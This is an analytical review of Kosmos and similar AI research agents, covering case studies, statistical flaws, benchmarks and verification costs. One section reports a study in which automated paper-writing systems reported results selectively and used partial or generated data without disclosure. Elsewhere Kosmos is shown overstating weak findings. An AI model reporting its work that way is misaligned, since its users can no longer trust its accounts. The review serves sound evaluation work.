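This comparison is also flawed because people had prepared the data and knew which question was worth asking before Kosmos received it. In the study of cooled mice, Kosmos was told in the prompt that the brain was protected only when the animals cooled down, and was asked which metabolic changes might explain this. It could therefore start from a finding that the original team had needed experiments to learn.

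Rodriques and Hinks argued that if the six-month figure is right, measures like METR's are too simple, because the length of task an agent can handle depends on the kind of task. That may be true, but Kosmos is weak evidence for it. A run consists of about 200 short tasks, up to ten at a time, which is different from sustaining one six-month project.

### Do longer runs find more?

The groups also rated Kosmos's output at cycles 5, 10 and 20, in an evaluation that Rodriques and Hinks describe as blinded. The estimated research time roughly doubled between cycles 5 and 20. According to Mitchener and colleagues, the number of valuable findings grew linearly with the number of cycles.

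"Linearly" overstates the gains from later cycles, at least in research time. If 20 cycles are worth 6.14 months and five cycles about half that, each of the first five adds about 0.6 months and each of the next fifteen about 0.2. Three points are also too few to distinguish a straight line from a curve that is starting to flatten.

One of the seven discoveries came from a longer, 35-cycle run on Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos wrote up its discoveries after cycle 8 and again after cycle 35, and the researchers found the earlier version more coherent. They therefore chose the storyline themselves, writing new titles and summaries based on the earlier version. Kosmos then produced a final report from these summaries and the rollouts of all 35 cycles.

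The groups also rated the findings from cycle 20 as moderately to completely novel, with moderate to high depth of reasoning. In the survey, each group rated only findings it had already picked out as valuable, so the ratings don't describe Kosmos's output as a whole.

### Seven discoveries

Mitchener and colleagues present three of the discoveries as replications and four as new contributions.

| Field and data | What Kosmos found | How people checked it | Status |
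| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metabolomics: brain chemistry of 17 mice, some cooled | Cooled brains seem to recycle more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Comparison with the original team's analysis, unpublished at the time | Replication |
| Materials science: conditions while making perovskite solar cells | Humidity during heating matters most | Comparison with a preprint later than the models' training data | Replication, plus one new relationship |
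| Connectomics: eight neural wiring maps from five species | Connection counts follow a log-normal distribution | Comparison with a preprint; control run | Replication |
| Genetics: blood proteins and heart scans | The protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart | Human analysis of the same data | New support for a known link |
| Genetics: variants linked to type 2 diabetes | One variant may protect by changing the activity of the gene *SSR1* | Other public databases | New mechanism proposed |
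| Proteomics: neurons from ten people with Alzheimer's disease | Proteins of the surrounding matrix decline faster after tau builds up | Repeat analyses; a second dataset | New method |
| Gene activity: brains of ageing mice | Vulnerable neurons lose flippases, which maintain the cell membrane | Repeat analyses; second mouse dataset; human dataset | New mechanism proposed |

None of the reported checks appears to involve a new laboratory experiment. Rodriques and Hinks wrote in November 2025 that laboratory tests of the flippase finding and other findings were under way.

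In the diabetes case, Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos devised a score for ranking genetic variants "without explicit instruction". Kosmos did choose the formula, but people had supplied most of the criteria it combines by writing a prompt that told Kosmos to rank the variants by agreement between datasets, experimental evidence and probability of causing the effect.

They then validated the score by showing that high-scoring variants had 3.3 times as much support from a laboratory method called ChIP-seq as low-scoring ones. The score already awards a point for ChIP-seq support, so this check is largely circular. Part of the proposed mechanism also depends on a p-value of 0.042, found after searching several databases for any of 12 regulatory proteins. A search that wide will often produce a p-value that low by chance. The link to *SSR1* has better support, because outside data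 show an association between the gene's activity and diabetes risk.

### The connectome run

Kosmos received measurements from eight connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. The measurements included each neuron's length, its number of synapses (the junctions where neurons communicate) and its number of partner neurons. The data came from a preprint by Piazza and colleagues, who had found that these quantities are log-normally distributed (their logarithms form a bell curve) and related to one another by power laws.

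Kosmos first rescaled the measurements, and the curves for different species nearly overlapped. It then ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which compare two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, and wrongly concluded that the distributions differed. A likely reason is that with 10,000 neurons in each sample, a gap of about two percentage points is enough for statistical significance, even though it is too small to notice on a graph.

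Kosmos corrected this in other rollouts, where it fitted several types of curve and found that the log-normal worked best for synapses and partners. It also found a power law linking synapses to length in seven of the eight datasets, while the preprint reported it in all eight. Kosmos's fitted values matched the preprint's less closely, with correlations of 0.77 for synapses and 0.46 for partners. The researchers calculated these correlations after excluding four impossible fits, which implied that a typical neuron had less than one connection.

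The preprint had been online since February 2025, so the language models might have seen it in training. Kosmos did not open it during the run, and Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run using models with earlier training cutoffs. Those models reproduced both main results, so memorisation is unlikely to explain them.

The prompt is harder to rule out as a source of help. It included a note that established network models had given conflicting results, and instructions to study the distributions and link the measures to each other. The preprint's main findings were on these same topics, so the prompt directed Kosmos to the relevant analyses, though Kosmos still had to find the right curves. Dániel Barabási co-wrote both the preprint and the Kosmos report, and helped design the case studies.

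### The SOD2 run

Here Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation to investigate which blood proteins affect scarring of the heart muscle. The method treats inheritance as a natural experiment, because people inherit gene variants more or less at random. Some variants raise the level of a protein, and if carriers also have less scarring, the protein may be protective. This inference fails if the variant affects the heart in some other way.

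A human analysis of the same data agreed almost completely with Kosmos's. Each analysis found 32 proteins that passed a strict significance threshold, and 31 were the same. The two sets of effect estimates for those 31 proteins had a correlation of 0.999. Both analyses ranked SOD2, an antioxidant enzyme, first, with higher levels linked to less scarring.

This is good evidence that Kosmos can correctly carry out an analysis when the prompt names the methods and suggests software packages for them, as it did here. It is weaker evidence for the biological finding, because two analyses that use the same dataset and method will share any errors in them. It is also unclear how much of the discovery to credit to Kosmos, since some Kosmos co-authors were already preparing a paper that applied the same approach to the same data.

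Kosmos's colocalisation step failed. This step tests whether the same variant drives both the protein level and the scarring, or whether two neighbouring variants are responsible. Many very small p-values were recorded as zero in the data, which led Kosmos to treat thousands of variants as the strongest signal, and clashing column names caused further errors. Kosmos did not fix the step and instead used fine-mapping, which pointed to a shared variant, as did the human analysis.

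Kosmos also proposed that the variant works by disrupting a site on SOD2's RNA where a small regulatory molecule, miR-222, attaches. Earlier research had found that miR-222 binds somewhere in that region, but no current database of predicted binding sites lists one at that position, so the explanation failed the check that the statistical result had passed.

### Flippases in ageing neurons

Kosmos received gene-activity data from mice aged 6 to 28 months and had to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, one of the first regions where tau accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere. Mitchener and colleagues present its answer as a new, clinically relevant discovery that the researchers who had produced and analysed the data had missed.

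Flippases are proteins that keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. When one of these fats, phosphatidylserine, appears on the outer side, it acts as an "eat me" signal, and microglia, the brain's immune cells, engulf the cell. Kosmos had found that the activity of *Atp10a*, a flippase gene, falls with age, and the activity of nine related genes had fallen too. Kosmos also found that genes for engulfing cells had become more active in microglia, and proposed that these cells might be removing the vulnerable neurons.

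The same pattern appeared in a mouse dataset from another laboratory, but the changes were smaller. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that this was partly because one study had sequenced whole cells and the other only nuclei. In human data, flippase activity in the entorhinal cortex was lower at an early stage of Alzheimer's disease than in people without tau there, but it was not lower in a region that the disease reaches later.

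These are useful checks, but Kosmos's own data-analysis agent did much of the checking. The researchers asked the agent to test the claim five times on each dataset. All five runs supported the claim in both the original data and the second mouse dataset, and four of five supported it in the human data. As with Robin's repeated analyses, the runs were not independent because the same agent did them all, and telling it what to look for may have biased the result.

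The biological evidence is also incomplete. Gene activity doesn't show whether phosphatidylserine reached the outside of the neurons or whether microglia ate those neurons. In old mice, *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons than in the resilient ones, which fits poorly with an explanation based on its loss. Other flippases might account for the difference, but the published argument doesn't establish whether they do.

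### How many runs?

Edison and its collaborators chose which discoveries to publish, and Mitchener and colleagues don't say how many runs it took to get the seven they reported. Seven good results from ten runs would make Kosmos a dependable tool, but if it took several hundred, a good result from any one $200 run would be unlikely.

There were certainly other runs, including preliminary ones for three of the discoveries. The solar-cell prompt includes a warning that Kosmos had "previously miscalculated" one of the measurements, so someone had already tried that task and adjusted the instructions. Rodriques and Hinks often ran Kosmos several times on one objective. This is sensible because its results vary, but it means a published run may be the best of several.

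### Finding what is valuable

Graders noticed that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims. It also invents unusual measures that may be statistically sound but are hard to interpret. Mitchener and colleagues attribute its low score on interpretation to a tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They add that their grading didn't test whether Kosmos had chosen the most promising analyses, so an entirely accurate report could still be of little use.

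The Kosmos paper concludes that the system's value lies in broad exploration that can "reliably uncover true and interesting phenomena", even if Kosmos is not always correct. The seven case studies support the claim that it can uncover such phenomena, but judging whether it does so reliably would require knowing the number of runs.

Someone also has to pick out the true and interesting parts of Kosmos's output. If a run makes three or four discoveries, each based on eight or nine rollouts, an expert would need 48 to 72 hours to recheck every rollout at the assumed two hours each. That is far less than 707 hours, so Kosmos could still save a lot of time when a run goes well. But the expert would have to do the same checking for a run that found nothing, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automated method for judging whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

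## Outside tests and comparable systems

The grades and case studies reported for Kosmos came from Edison and its collaborators. An independent test in radiation biology gave more mixed results. The testers judged one of three hypotheses well supported, one uncertain and one false. Other evidence is indirect and comes from similar systems or general-purpose models doing similar work. These systems and models can often carry out an analysis that someone has specified, but they are less reliable over long chains of analysis and at judging what a result means.

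### Three hypotheses in radiation biology

Within weeks of Kosmos's launch, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested each of three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public radiation datasets against a random baseline.

Repeating an analysis shows whether someone else gets the same number, but not whether the number is unusual. In tumour data, the activity of many genes rises and falls together, especially those involved in cell division, so almost any handful of genes may track how a cancer progresses. Nusrat and Nusrat cite Venet, Dumont and Detours, who reported in 2011 that most random gene signatures are significantly associated with breast cancer outcome. A finding that 12 particular genes predict relapse can therefore reproduce perfectly even if random genes predict it equally well. One can test for this by repeating the calculation with thousands of random gene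 sets and counting how many do as well. The 85.5% accuracy that Mitchener and colleagues reported for data-analysis statements measures whether they could be reproduced, so it doesn't address this problem.

| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly through the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
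| The gene *OGT* predicts how strongly radiation turns one group of genes down | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene *CDO1* predicts how strongly radiation turns another group up | The same 16 lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene signature predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.7% |

Four cell lines are too few to test the p53 hypothesis, which Nusrat and Nusrat called false. Four items have 24 possible orders, and 18 of these (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.4 in one direction or the other, almost exactly the share that the random gene sets produced. Even a perfect correlation would turn up by chance in two of the 24 orders, or 8% of the time, so the data could not have confirmed the hypothesis at the usual 5% threshold. Kosmos was therefore wrong to present it as a discovery.

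The success is also less secure than it looks, because Kosmos may have chosen *CDO1* by searching the dataset for genes with strong correlations. Any gene chosen that way would tend to pass this test, so beating all but 39 of 10,000 random genes would be impressive only if Kosmos had named *CDO1* before seeing the data. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that new data or an experiment would be better.

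The prostate signature's score correctly predicted whose cancer would return first in about 61% of comparable pairs of patients, a measure called concordance, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers still rated the signature uncertain because 37% of random signatures had an equally large hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk rises with the score. That comparison is hard to interpret because a hazard ratio depends on the score's units, and the researchers don't describe putting the scores on a common scale.

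Three hypotheses are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a user can receive a fluent account of a pattern based on only four data points, and that a simple calculation is enough to reveal the problem.

### OpenScientist: a general coding agent with a notebook

OpenScientist, a free, open-source system, works much as Kosmos does. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the Kosmos report, describes a loop that runs ten times by default. In each round, the system reviews its earlier findings, runs new analyses, reads PubMed abstracts and saves its conclusions in a structured file, which it later uses to write a report. But OpenScientist runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, with a public collection of instructions for scientific tasks. All runs in the preprint used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a run typically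 cost less than $10.

The preprint has four case studies, which experts in each field assessed. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in November 2026, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, adds a fifth, a blinded comparison on protein data in which OpenScientist agreed with an independent human analysis.

In the first study, OpenScientist had to find which blood marker best predicts amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Its answer matched a separate human analysis, but only after Roberts and colleagues had run it ten times, correcting the prompt and the data as they went. Along the way, it had read empty cells as zeros, which counted people without a brain scan as having no amyloid, and had treated duplicate records as different people. A user who knew the data less well might have accepted the result of an earlier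 run.

In the second study, OpenScientist built a model to predict survival from proteins in the blood of 500 people. The model reached a concordance of 0.796 on data it had not trained on, compared with 0.615 for age and sex alone, and ranked third against published models on the same dataset. This is probably OpenScientist's clearest success, because testing on unseen data gives an objective score.

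In the third study, on neurons containing tangles of the protein tau, OpenScientist's calculations of the changes in gene activity correlated at 0.983 with an expert's own, but its interpretation was weaker. It included the gene *TMEM175* in its proposed mechanism because the change in that gene's activity was statistically significant, although the difference was only about 1%. The cells came from eight donors, and treating cells from one person as independent makes tiny differences look significant. Kosmos also tends to treat statistically significant results as if they were important.

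In the fourth study, OpenScientist proposed four hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that develops through milder stages. It then tested them on a second dataset and, as a control, on a copy in which the researchers had shuffled the disease-stage labels. It found 6,653 differences in gene activity in the real data and 582 in the shuffled copy. Roberts and colleagues present the contrast as evidence that the system can tell signal from noise, but 582 is worryingly high, because an analysis that properly corrects for testing thousands of genes should usually find no differences in shuffled data.

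The researchers also credit OpenScientist with rejecting one of its own hypotheses in both datasets, because the step from normal cells to the earliest stage showed the largest change in each. But the shuffled labels contain no information about disease, so something other than biology, such as group sizes, may be producing the pattern. The researchers concede in their discussion that some hypotheses kept statistical support in randomised data, but the preprint's abstract does not mention this.

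Roberts and colleagues published a summary of every query they ran during testing and explained how they chose the featured cases, but Mitchener and colleagues gave no such account for Kosmos.

### How much does the scaffolding add?

Kosmos has a lot of scaffolding, the software around a model that divides up its work, stores results and determines what happens next. OpenScientist has less, yet it produced similar kinds of analysis with some of the same faults, which suggests that much of the systems' ability comes from the underlying model.

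Results on BixBench, an earlier benchmark from FutureHouse's researchers, also suggest that newer models need less scaffolding. The best agents initially answered about 17–21% of its open-ended bioinformatics questions correctly. Zhang, in *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, reports nearly full marks for newer general models given added scientific instructions, though part of the rise came from curators removing or revising ambiguous questions. Edison's decision to rebuild Kosmos around a single agent that writes its own code is also consistent with newer models needing less scaffolding.

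Nobody appears to have published a test that gives Kosmos and a simpler agent the same model, data and budget, so none of this is a direct comparison. Kosmos's scale could still matter for broad questions. The difference in cost is also less meaningful than it seems, because $200 was the price Edison charged for a Kosmos run, while the OpenScientist figure is the cost of running the system.

### Carrying out a plan and choosing one

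Edison also tests general models on biological data analysis. For *BixBench3* (2026), Koch, Wassie and colleagues, who all work at Edison, built 20 tasks from published studies. Each task gives an agent the raw data, a research objective and instructions on which methods to use. The agent must produce 138 outputs in total, such as tables of genes whose activity changed, and a program compares them with the published versions. An output passes if it is close enough to preserve the main biological interpretation, a threshold the researchers set with experts' help.

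In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 48% on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3*, the best of 13 models. By 16 October, Gemini 4 Argon led the benchmark's leaderboard (2026) with 52%. The 13 original models made only one attempt at each task, so small gaps between the leaders may not mean much. Some failures were clerical. For example, Claude Opus 5 lost points on three tasks because it formatted its outputs incorrectly.

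The effect of longer analyses is less clear than Edison suggests. In a summary of *BixBench3*, Koch (2026) writes that performance generally declined along the pipeline, citing pass rates of 30% for outputs made directly from raw data and 24% for those at least three steps away. The full paper also reports a rate of 44% for outputs two steps away. Dataset size had a clearer effect. Models averaged 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data and 10% on those with more than 100.

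Kosmos is not on the leaderboard. The smallest task has 7 gigabytes of raw data, and the 2025 version could handle only about 5 gigabytes, so it could not have attempted any of the tasks. Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page describes such tests as partly a way to guide its development, so a score for the new version would be informative.

BixBench3 is also limited in a more basic way as evidence about automated discovery, because its prompts specify the methods. This is necessary because an agent that chose a different valid method could produce outputs that the program would mark wrong. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows that a model can execute a plan but doesn't show that it can decide which questions are worth asking.

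Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, looked more closely at where execution fails. Their pipeline starts with video of fruit flies and ends with a statistical test of whether altering particular neurons changes how the flies walk. General coding agents reliably completed several of its seven stages when given one stage at a time. They passed none of the trials on tracking the flies' bodies, where they had neither correct answers nor a measure of success to work towards.

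No agent that attempted the whole pipeline produced an acceptable final comparison. Agents also did worse on some stages that the researchers graded independently of earlier ones, so accumulated errors can't fully explain the failure. The agents sometimes plotted intermediate results to check them, as scientists do, but mostly misread the plots or failed to act on them. The study used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better.

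Research on AI itself provides a test of the less structured part, because an agent can run all the experiments on a computer. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for the work, as described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and researchers may be hard to convince when an answer differs from their own. Even so, the difference between the agents' engineering and their results resembles the gap between analysis and interpretation in Kosmos's grades.

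### Errors that a finished paper hides

Some systems also write the final paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested two that do machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The more you automate, the less you see*. They list Robin among comparable systems but did not test Robin or Kosmos.

The researchers invented a task that models could not have seen in training, which was to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They then looked for four kinds of bad practice.

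In the first test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to evaluate a method. More than 80% of Agent Laboratory's choices were among the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easier datasets when it could see the best existing scores.

The researchers found no clear sign that either system had improperly accessed the test data. But both often used only part of the data, or generated new data, without disclosing it in the paper. The researchers also did not find that the systems deliberately chose measures that flattered their results, although the systems did not consistently use the ones they were told to use.

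The most serious problem was selective reporting. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate results to choose from, then reversed the candidates' ranking on the test data while leaving their training and validation scores unchanged. The change should not affect a sound selection method, because researchers are supposed to reserve test data for a final check. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst one nearly half the time. This happened because both systems show test scores to the language model that picks the winner, which favours results that scored well by chance.

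Readers would struggle to notice these flaws. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them using only the finished paper, it was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 81.5%. The researchers had planted some of the flaws, so the figures might differ for errors that arise naturally.

Kosmos's reports give readers some of this information by linking each statement to a paper or notebook. The links are less useful for spotting selective reporting, because the evidence for it is in the analyses a report leaves out. Kosmos has many opportunities to report selectively, since most of a run's rollouts contribute to no reported discovery.

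### The cost of checking

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer can check many proofs line by line. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) argue that easy checking helps explain this progress. A system that can test each candidate almost immediately can try enormous numbers and keep the few that work. In biology, each test is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question.

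If a fifth of a system's proofs were wrong, a proof checker would discard them with little effort, but a reader of a Kosmos report has to work out which fifth of its statements is wrong. Laboratory work is slower than proof checking and may not settle the matter, as with Robin's ripasudil result. In both mathematics and biology, a correct result can still be unimportant.

Biologists have some checks that are easy to run, including comparisons with random gene sets and shuffled labels. A system like Kosmos could run them on every claim before reporting it, and Nusrat and Nusrat suggest automating part of this work. These checks can filter out meaningless patterns, but they can't establish causation.

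Like Robin, Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by comparing them in pairs, but it also combines and revises the best ones and ranks them again. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, largely against scientific literature and data. This can catch ideas that contradict known facts or have already been published, but it helps less with truly original ideas, for which there may be little literature to consult.

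People did all of Robin's bench work, but another approach is to automate the experiments. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have connected language models and automated reasoning software to Eve, a laboratory robot originally built for drug discovery. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the university reports that the system proposes questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and uses them to refine its hypotheses.

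Robots save labour, but they can't speed up the biological processes being studied. Yeast suits this approach because it grows quickly and researchers already know its genome and metabolism well. Testing a treatment for dry AMD would take years of observing patients, however many robots were available. Ross King, the study's senior author, expects people to remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

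### Commercial use

Drug companies have shown interest in Edison's agents, and Edison's partnership with Incyte suggests that at least one considers them useful. This is weak evidence that the agents' conclusions are accurate, because a company with its own laboratories can profit from a tool that is usually wrong if tests cost little compared with the value of a success. For example, if a test costs $50,000 and a correct hypothesis is worth $5 million, a tool that is right once in 50 attempts would bring in twice what the tests cost.

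Companies may also buy such a tool to search the literature faster or to avoid falling behind competitors. They have little reason to publish failed leads, and drug development is too slow for a partnership announced in May 2026 to have shown yet whether Kosmos's hypotheses produce better medicines.
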